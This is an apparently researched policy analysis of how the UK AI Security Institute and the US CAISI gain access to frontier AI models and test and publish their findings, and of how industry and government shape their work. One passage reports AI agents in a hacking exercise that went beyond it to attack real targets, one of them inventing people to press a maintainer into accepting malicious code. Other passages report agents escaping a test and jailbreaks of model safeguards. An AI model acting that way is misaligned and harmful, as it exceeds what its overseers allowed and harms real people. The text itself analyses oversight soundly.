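On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems first, "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

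The request was one of several that year. In June the White House had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), no American company had previously been asked to restrict a model before its launch. CNBC's sources, cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, said the White House also took over deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access programmes. These programmes included Glasswing, through which Anthropic's customers got Mythos 5.1. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

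It's therefore hard to say how much of the decision on Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's own. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to a summary of the Financial Times' reporting in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, but nobody had confirmed this. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later reported as fact that Anthropic withheld it because of the American request. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" supports LBC's account. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra in the same period, which seems to be evidence against that account, though American officials may already have finished their own review. The table lists separately what each side is known to have done.

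| Models, 2026 | Washington's part | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Export controls barred foreign nationals from using them | Anthropic withdrew them worldwide for several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, early September | No reported objection to British tests | OpenAI let UK AISI test it before release |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Possibly a request, which British officials suspected | Anthropic gave it to US organisations only, without explaining why |
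| Other new models, late September | A request to withhold them from UK AISI until US review | Neither company commented |

Only the June controls clearly left Anthropic no legal choice. A White House request is weaker than an order, but the same government had recently pulled Anthropic's models from the world market, so the company would think hard before ignoring one. Anthropic could have explained itself to the British government, but Bloomberg reported that it didn't.

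The September request only partly supports the charge of industry influence. It shows that UK AISI depends on others, as the critics say, but the pressure came from a government and fell on the companies as well as the institute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sought the request, and one British fear was of a "wider protectionist shift" among American firms, which is a different concern from capture.

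### Seventeen days

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to the Telegraph, he had lobbied for the change. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that in his speech he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives.

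*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) states that UK AISI's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so it measures how long the public knew about the request. UK AISI may have gone without access to some models for longer, because Mythos 5.1 had come out almost six weeks before the reversal.

The scope of the reversal is also uncertain. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the White House's request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that ministers never confirmed that UK AISI had lost access more widely. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions. In December the government told an MP that UK AISI had strong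 relationships with developers, "including Anthropic", and continued to test the most capable models before deployment. The answer, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), didn't name the models.

"When you're reliant on someone else's technology," Narayan said, "you have to be clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last. He was still confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

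### Access by legal right

The EU AI Office can demand what the British and American institutes have to request. It acts for the European Commission, which the AI Act gives these powers over developers of general-purpose models:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over documents and other information about a model.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the company has complied, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for the job, and can ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.
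- Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a company that refuses access or gives false information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so by early December the office had little record of using them against companies that resist.

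With a legal right of access, the office has less reason to worry about offending a company, because a company that dislikes one evaluation can't lawfully refuse the next. The law also sets a fine for refusing, which rises with the company's turnover.

But the right doesn't give the office everything that UK AISI gets by agreement. The Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, whereas the voluntary agreements are meant to allow tests before a model goes on sale. Companies send the office their safety reasoning under the Code of Practice, but this doesn't replace a test. Anthropic sold Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the EU would probably have had no right to evaluate it in September either. Formal powers are also slower, since an evaluation under Article 92 may begin only after a request for documents, while a cooperative company can open an interface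 in an afternoon.

The office would still need the company's help. Its engineers have to set up access and explain how the model works, and a company that obeys an order reluctantly can do both badly. The threat of a fine makes this less likely, but testers who don't know what the company has left out may never complain about it.

### Would a British law end the dependence?

British ministers moved towards compulsory tests in 2026 but did not commit to them. In August Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at regulation "if the right mechanism and lever changes in time". According to ITPro's *Reports*, he said the priority was keeping people safe, rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also called Britain's early access to frontier models "really, really unique", shared only with the US. He spoke a month before Mythos 5.1 and seven weeks before news of the White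 House's request.

In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She was writing about OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and hacked another company, so she was concerned with control over models as well as access to them.

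In November, Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took a firmer view in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised UK AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release. It listed the lack of statutory access powers as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It also noted that most leading developers are based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction.

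The committee wanted an AI safety bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. UK AISI would provide technical advice. This division would ease the bargaining problem, because its testers would no longer need companies' goodwill to get models, or have to threaten companies themselves.

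Prime Minister Andy Burnham continued to rely on persuasion. At the end of November he asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wanted an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage risks. The government's own AI bill remained stalled.

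Such a law would probably work on a company that wants to sell a model in Britain and simply prefers not to have it tested, because the company would have to accept the test or give up the British market. The law's leverage depends on the size of that market, which is much smaller than the EU's. A developer could launch elsewhere first and leave British users waiting, which would put pressure on ministers to relax the rule.

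A British law would do far less against an American restriction. In June the European Commission, despite having a law and a large market, could only object that US export controls should not discriminate against partners. If the US government forbids an export that British law requires, a Californian company will almost certainly obey the US government. Oxford researchers warned MPs that decisions taken abroad can quickly cut off Britain's access (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*).

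The American case shows that a government can have leverage over model testing without the legal power to require it. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can compel a company to submit a model. But the US government can block exports and has persuaded companies to limit their launches, so American developers have strong reasons to cooperate with CAISI. Britain has no comparable leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic. A statute could let it require tests of models sold to British customers, but it would still need the US government's consent to access models kept in the US.

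## What the institutes test, find and publish

An institute with early access to a model can still be of little use to the public if it tests only what the company wants tested or withholds bad results. The published work of UK AISI and CAISI shows how far each has avoided these problems.

### What they test

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing, covers six areas:

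- cyberattacks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in code;
- chemistry and biology, including laboratory advice that could help somebody make a weapon;
- autonomy, meaning how long a task a model can complete without help;
- loss of control, for example whether a model could copy itself onto other computers or deliberately do badly in a test;
- safeguards, meaning how hard it is to make a model break its developer's rules;
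- effects on society, such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

CAISI's published tests cover cyberattacks, software engineering, science, mathematics and safeguards. It also tests for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to trick an AI agent into working for them.

Neither institute does much on discrimination, labour, privacy or market power. UK AISI's list of posts up to October 2026 has none devoted to discrimination or market power. It does include a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity, which treats labour mostly from the employer's side, and an international exercise that tested whether agents leak sensitive information. Unlike the other three topics, market power can't be measured by testing a model.

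### Whether the choice suits the companies

When UK AISI dropped bias from its work in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that many harms to people would go unaddressed. The narrower scope may suit companies for two reasons. First, if testers found that a model rejected loan applicants because of their race, the applicants might sue the lender or the developer, whereas a company can often patch a security flaw and keep selling the model. Second, a finding that a model is dangerous can help sell it by showing that it is powerful.

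In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was so good at hacking that the company was spending over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. UK AISI then tested the model and called it "a step up" from earlier ones. The finding may well be right, but it also gave official support to a claim that made Anthropic's product look impressive.

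The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected more to how UK AISI might test than to its choice of subject. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence. But she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations "insulated from industry partnerships".

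The AI Security Institute gives national security and public safety as the reason for its scope, and ministers said other programmes were dealing with bias. In the US, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted CAISI to keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards", according to the US Department of Commerce. Judging a model's advice on weapons may take classified knowledge, while a university can study bias in a released product. That is a good practical reason to put security first, but it doesn't explain why an institute with early access to a model shouldn't also check it for discrimination.

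Security tests can also do companies serious harm. A flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's newest models led to the US export controls of June 2026, so a company that wanted testers to stick to subjects that couldn't hurt it would be unlikely to choose security.

### Eight evaluations

At the end of 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, naming both companies. The table lists eight later publications. A "jailbreak" is a way to get round a model's safeguards, and a "system card" is the document in which a company describes a new model's abilities and risks. Companies rarely say whether a result was unwelcome, so the column on unwelcome results is a judgement based on the results.

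| Date | Model | Company named? | Main result | Unwelcome to the company? | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Behind US models in performance, cost and security | Yes | CAISI's page |
| December 2025 | More than 30 frontier systems | No | Testers found a jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested | Hardly, as readers can't tell whose model did worst | UK AISI's page |
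| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | First model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Partly, though it supported Anthropic's own claims | UK AISI's page |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Yes | A jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test | Yes | OpenAI's system card |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | About eight months behind the best US models, but good value | Mixed | CAISI's page |
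| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks | Yes | Both institutes' pages |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations | Yes | UK AISI's page |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models | Yes | UK AISI's page |

The August publication, UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm.

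The companies could reply that UK AISI had switched off their cyber filters and deliberately given the agents internet access, so ordinary customers would not have seen this behaviour. The institute accepted this and also admitted mistakes. It did not monitor the exercise live, and in some runs it wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

The September finding on GPT-6 Astra is better evidence of independence than the August incident, because the attacks took place in simulations and outsiders would not otherwise have known about them. UK AISI published the finding four days after the news that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute. The institute named OpenAI even though it had good reason to want the company's goodwill at the time.

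The *Trends Report* is much gentler on individual companies. It compares two leading systems released six months apart. UK AISI's experts took about ten minutes to get past the first system's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past the second's. The report finds that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them, and hardly at all on how capable the model is. It calls the two systems only "Model A" and "Model B", so customers can't choose the safer supplier and the weaker company isn't embarrassed. UK AISI says it wanted to illustrate general trends rather than compare developers.

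### How much stays unpublished

UK AISI had tested over 30 models by the time it released the *Trends Report*. Its list of posts up to then shows three reports on particular companies' models, covering five models in total. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had until then mainly shared results inside government and with AI companies. The developers therefore learned far more than the public did from these publicly funded tests.

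UK AISI became more open in 2026. By the end of October it had published at least seven more reports with results on named models, including several unfavourable to OpenAI or Anthropic.

CAISI published much less about American models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported more than 40 CAISI evaluations in May 2026. By then, CAISI had published five reports on particular models, including the two joint ones from 2024. The comparison is rough, since CAISI doesn't define an evaluation and one report can cover several models, but even a generous count leaves most of the work unpublished.

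NIST's list of CAISI publications includes no report devoted to an American company's model after the one on o1 in December 2024. All the later reports on particular models are about Chinese ones. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a White House order in June 2026 to pause public reports on model reviews, but CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July.

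This fits the bargaining problem. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, so CAISI doesn't need the companies' permission and can't lose access by offending them. But President Trump's AI Action Plan also directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Its silence about American models could come from fear of losing access, from political orders or from both.

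### The reports on Chinese models

CAISI's first report on a Chinese developer, in September 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the results were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
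- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions.
- With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

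The obvious objection is that a government testing body was promoting American products. This is hard to deny given Lutnick's statement on the report, in which he said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement was a strong endorsement of American developers, whether or not any of them had sought it. Supporters of the reports also link them to American competitiveness. After the June order, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) presented publication as a way to maintain "America's Competitive Edge".

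The reports themselves are more careful than the politicians. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) combined the results of many benchmarks with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and fits them to this equation:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI rescaled the scores so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times as high. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model about as capable as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with models only two months old.

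The result depends on which benchmarks are included, and a biased tester could pick those on which American models do well. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance. It used some private tests, which a developer can't train its model to pass. It also published a result in DeepSeek's favour, finding that V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

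Other reports also had mixed results. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat all the American models in CAISI's comparison on one mathematics test but was behind the leaders on cyber and software tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. However, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

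The GLM-5.2 report acknowledges a weakness in the comparison of safeguards. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters that their developers add for ordinary customers. Tests of GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service might have given different results. CAISI's method is a fair test of what someone who downloads the model can do with it, but not of whether Z.ai's service has weaker safeguards than the American services.

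UK AISI's results are a useful check because it has no instructions to prove that American AI dominates. In July 2026 it joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3 on the same simulated network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had completed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

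In separate tests, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The tests covered only cyber skills, so the result isn't directly comparable with CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it supports the claim of a lead and suggests that the lead is shrinking. CAISI's figures therefore look broadly sound. The better complaint is that American customers get detailed public warnings about Chinese models but no equivalent reports on the American models most of them use.

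### Who sees the findings first

The company normally learns the results before the public does. This is sensible when testers find a jailbreak, because the company can repair its safeguards before attackers learn of the flaw. Early notice also lets the company correct mistakes. But the company might press the institute to soften or drop a conclusion, and the published terms of CAISI's agreements don't say whether it can do so.

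Sometimes the company also writes the public account of an institute's findings. OpenAI wrote the system card section that describes the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, although UK AISI published a separate report on the model's cyber skills. OpenAI disclosed the jailbreak and how long it took to develop. But a company that controls the text can decide how much detail to include and what to put beside it. In the system card's next paragraph, OpenAI reports that its final safeguards had blocked every serious jailbreak found in other outside tests.

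Institutes have several legitimate reasons to withhold information:

- Details of dangerous tasks, such as those on biological weapons, could help people who want to carry them out. The *Trends Report* leaves them out for this reason.
- A jailbreak remains useful to attackers until the company has fixed it.
- Developers can train their models on published test questions, which makes later scores meaningless.
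- Tests may reveal trade secrets about an unreleased model, or draw on classified information.

These reasons justify leaving out parts of a report, but not hiding that a test took place. They also don't explain why the *Trends Report* had to conceal which company's safeguards failed in ten minutes. A report can name the company and state how long an attack took without explaining how to repeat it, as results such as the GPT-5.5 finding show.

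### Whether findings change releases

Companies have changed their safeguards because of the institutes' work. Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that watch for jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found weaknesses before and after the models' release, which helped Anthropic strengthen the filters. CyberScoop reports that NIST's work with OpenAI also exposed two flaws in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but researchers combined them with a hijacking technique, which could have let an attacker take over the computer systems an agent was using and pose as the agent's user on websites.

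There is much less evidence that an institute's finding has delayed a launch. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI made several changes and gave the institute a new version. A configuration fault in that version meant UK AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI launched the model without that check, relying on its own tests and those of other outside testers. This is probably the clearest example of the limits of a purely advisory institute, since a regulator could have made OpenAI wait until UK AISI had a working version to test.

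UK AISI's discovery of a partial jailbreak may have contributed to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5, but nobody has shown that it did. The institute's red-team leader, Xander Davies, announced on 9 June 2026 that the team had developed the jailbreak within a few hours of getting access. The US government imposed its export controls within days. But according to The Wall Street Journal, cited by SiliconANGLE (2026), it was a separate report from Amazon that had alarmed the Commerce Department.

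When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with an extra filter, it wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is direct legitimation, because a company is citing a public body's praise to support its own product. CAISI may fully agree with that statement, but NIST's list has no CAISI report on Fable 5, so readers have only Anthropic's account and can't check what the researchers tested or what reservations they had.

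OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best candidate for a model whose public launch waited for an institute. After OpenAI limited the initial release on 26 June at the US government's request, CAISI did more testing and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public launch followed on 9 July. OpenAI accepted the delay but wrote in its blog post announcing the limited release that it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default", as Fortune (2026) reported. The episode counts against the idea that CAISI's tests only ever serve the companies, but the government had asked for the restriction before these extra tests, and no public account connects the delay to anything CAISI found.

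### Publication by default

Institutes can currently decide case by case whether to publish an evaluation. A publish-by-default rule would require them to publish every evaluation unless they had a specific reason not to. In each report, they would have to name the company and the exact version of the model, and state how long the testers had and which safeguards were switched on. The company could correct factual errors and add a reply, but it couldn't veto the conclusions.

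The institute could publish results on a model's abilities on the day the company released it, but hold back a jailbreak for a set period while the company repaired the flaw. Computer security researchers already handle software flaws in much this way. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have explored how far those practices could apply to AI safeguards. If a flaw was impossible to repair, the institute could still report how serious it was without describing the method.

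Some results would have to stay secret for longer, particularly those that depend on classified knowledge or concern a model the company hasn't announced. But the institute could still publish how many tests it ran each year, how many results it withheld, and why. The public would learn much more from CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations if it came with this breakdown.

A firm rule would also protect the testers, because a company couldn't blame an official for publishing a damaging result if the institute had no choice. But under a voluntary system, a company could still refuse to hand over its next model, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. The rule would work best if the law also guaranteed access, or if all the leading developers accepted it together.

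## Money, staff and commercial agreements

A rule requiring an institute to publish its results would stop a company from vetoing a report, but the company could still influence the people who write it with money or jobs, or by becoming an important supplier to the ministry that runs the institute.

### Public budgets

Taxpayers fund the core work of both the British and American institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave UK AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers promised another £120 million without saying over what period.

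CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Other governments have also promised modest sums. Canada announced C$50 million over five years in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million in 2025.

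Google alone committed £5 billion to AI infrastructure and research in Britain (Fortune, 2025), about 75 times UK AISI's annual budget. The comparison is crude because much of that money will go on buildings and computers, but it helps to explain why an institute can't match AI companies' salaries.

Public money can also come with a commercial purpose. NIST asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists the aims as testing and security research, as well as "global adoption of American AI" and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". American developers can benefit from those aims without any company paying CAISI.

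Parts of the industry want the institutes to have more money. The trade body techUK asked for a larger UK AISI budget before the Treasury announced one, and called the increase a "welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*. The group values the institute partly for the credibility it gives Britain abroad. This support is evidence against the view that industry wants weak testers, but it is consistent with companies finding an official tester useful.

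### What companies contribute

The clearest exception to public funding is the Alignment Project, a grant fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. It pays for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Companies help in several ways:

- OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million total.
- Amazon Web Services supplies free cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).
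- Anthropic also supplies computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.
- Microsoft joined in February 2026 with support that the government didn't break down.

The money goes to outside researchers, so it doesn't pay the people who test OpenAI's models. OpenAI also had little chance to influence the first round of grants. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 after a review by experts and a moderation board. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant paid for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted and didn't affect the selection. That is plausible for the first round, but applicants to later rounds will know from the start who the backers are.

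The fund's advisers are a better reason for concern, because AISI gives them the job of guiding its "direction and research focus". One is Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board. The UK government announced OpenAI's money in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. The academics can have conflicts too. Yoshua Bengio is an adviser, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the first grants. He may have stood aside from that decision, but UK AISI's announcement of the grants didn't mention it.

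A much larger company contribution will go to a separate body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The Treasury's plan includes £100 million for the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies' share could therefore be twice the public share at face value, although the credits cost them less than that to supply. The credits also give scientists a reason to build their methods around those companies' models. The main risk is that the lab will come to depend on its suppliers, since it doesn't test AI companies.

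UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces joint research with the company, including shared data, joint publications and teams working together. They will study how to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and how AI affects the economy. Joint work gives testers knowledge they can't get from outside, but it also makes them co-authors with employees of a company whose next model they may have to criticise.

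None of this seems to have made UK AISI lenient so far, since some of its most damaging reports have been about two funders. It published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks seven months after OpenAI joined the fund, and its August incident report was most critical of Anthropic, a backer since the start. A funder might still have avoided some criticism without outsiders knowing.

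### Why institutes hire from the companies

Most people who know how to train and test frontier models learned at a company that builds them. An institute that refused to hire them would have to rely on what the companies told it, and that is an older and better documented route to industry influence than hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty".

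UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Many took a pay cut to join, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint, which suggests that they care about the work. Several senior people in the two institutes came from leading developers:

- Jade Leung, UK AISI's vice-chair and formerly its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. She has also been the prime minister's AI adviser.
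- Geoffrey Irving, who became UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- Pawan Mudigonda, a research director at UK AISI, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, according to UK AISI.
- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at CAISI, led work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

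Past employment at an AI company can also make an official less independent of politicians. For example, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director after four days.

Kwak's theory of cultural capture predicts that institute staff who came from AI companies will share the companies' assumptions, such as the belief that better engineering can solve most safety problems. Yet former OpenAI staff held senior posts at UK AISI while it published unfavourable results about OpenAI. The non-disclosure agreements that bind UK AISI's staff make it impossible to check fully for such influence, because a tester who thought a report too soft couldn't easily say so in public.

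### Jobs after government

An official who hopes to work for a company has a stronger motive to please it than one who used to work there. The best-known American official to move to an AI company is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI. Under her, the institute signed its first testing agreements and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. She left government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year to run a team that promotes the use of its models in fields such as health and education. Nobody has shown that she favoured Anthropic while in office.

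Rishi Sunak became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, 15 months after he stopped being prime minister. The committee that reviewed ministers' new jobs at the time saw a risk that people would think he was offering the companies unfair access to government. It barred him from lobbying the British government for them until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give the pay to charity. The chair of a government-backed British innovation agency has also taken a prominent role at Anthropic. MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* reports that the company promised he would stay out of any matter involving it.

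The waiting periods do little to remove the motive. A former British cabinet minister normally waits at least three months before taking an outside job and may not lobby the government for two years. American law permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government on specific cases they handled, and senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year. These rules limit what people do for a new employer, but they don't stop a company from hiring someone who has just supervised tests of its models, or stop that person from hoping for the job during the tests.

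### Shares and declarations

The British rules on investments are stricter. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired UK AISI and the taskforce before it since June 2023. His conflict agreement, published by the UK government, barred him from holding investments directly related to the institute's work, and he agreed to sell his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. DSIT's appointees must also declare any interests, their own or close relatives', that could conflict with their duties (DSIT, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, 2024).

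The UK government also published the terms of another adviser, who had to try to sell a stake in the AI company Faculty as soon as reasonably possible. The department's top civil servant could decide whether it was appropriate for the adviser to keep any gain above the stake's value on the day before the appointment began. The adviser had to stay out of all public procurement decisions, but could keep small passive interests in investment funds that might own shares in AI companies.

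These measures deal well with the risk that an official will profit from a favourable decision. Friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to regulate. Hogarth's case also shows that disclosure rules draw attention to well-managed conflicts while unreported ones stay hidden, so a list of declared interests is a poor guide to which officials have the worst conflicts.

### The influence of philanthropic funders

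Some critics think that wealthy donors, more than AI companies, taught the field to worry about catastrophes. Their main example is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and gives great weight to risks that could kill huge numbers of people.

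In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the foundation was using a fellowship programme to pay for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him these advisers drew attention from harms such as bias to speculative disasters. The foundation also funded research groups that later supplied the institutes with people and ideas, including the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded before he joined the American institute. METR, which originated company safety policies, began as that centre's testing team.

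Some donors have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which backs the Alignment Project.

But the donors' network has often wanted stricter rules than companies did. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a group that Open Philanthropy had funded, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. If donors did shape the institutes' outlook, another explanation for why officials and companies worry about the same dangers is that many of them learned from the same researchers. Critics can also object that a few rich people may have had more say than the public in which AI risks governments study, even if those people wanted tougher laws. The grants show that donors had the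 means to influence this choice, but not that an institute would otherwise have chosen different tests, and many scientists without such funding worry about the same dangers.

### Three memoranda with AI companies

In 2025 DSIT signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three are voluntary and not legally binding. They cover much more than safety:

| Company, 2025 | Safety and security | Public services | Infrastructure, science and business |
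|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Continued research with UK AISI on models' abilities and security risks | AI tools to help citizens find government information and use services online | Supply chains for AI and future infrastructure; support for start-ups, universities and science; data on how people use AI |
| OpenAI, July | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI, joint safety research and safeguards | Use of models across government, including justice, defence and education | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres; research facilities |
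| Google DeepMind, December | Priority access to frontier models for UK AISI; joint research; work on cyber defence | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum | Automated laboratories; priority access to scientific models for British researchers |

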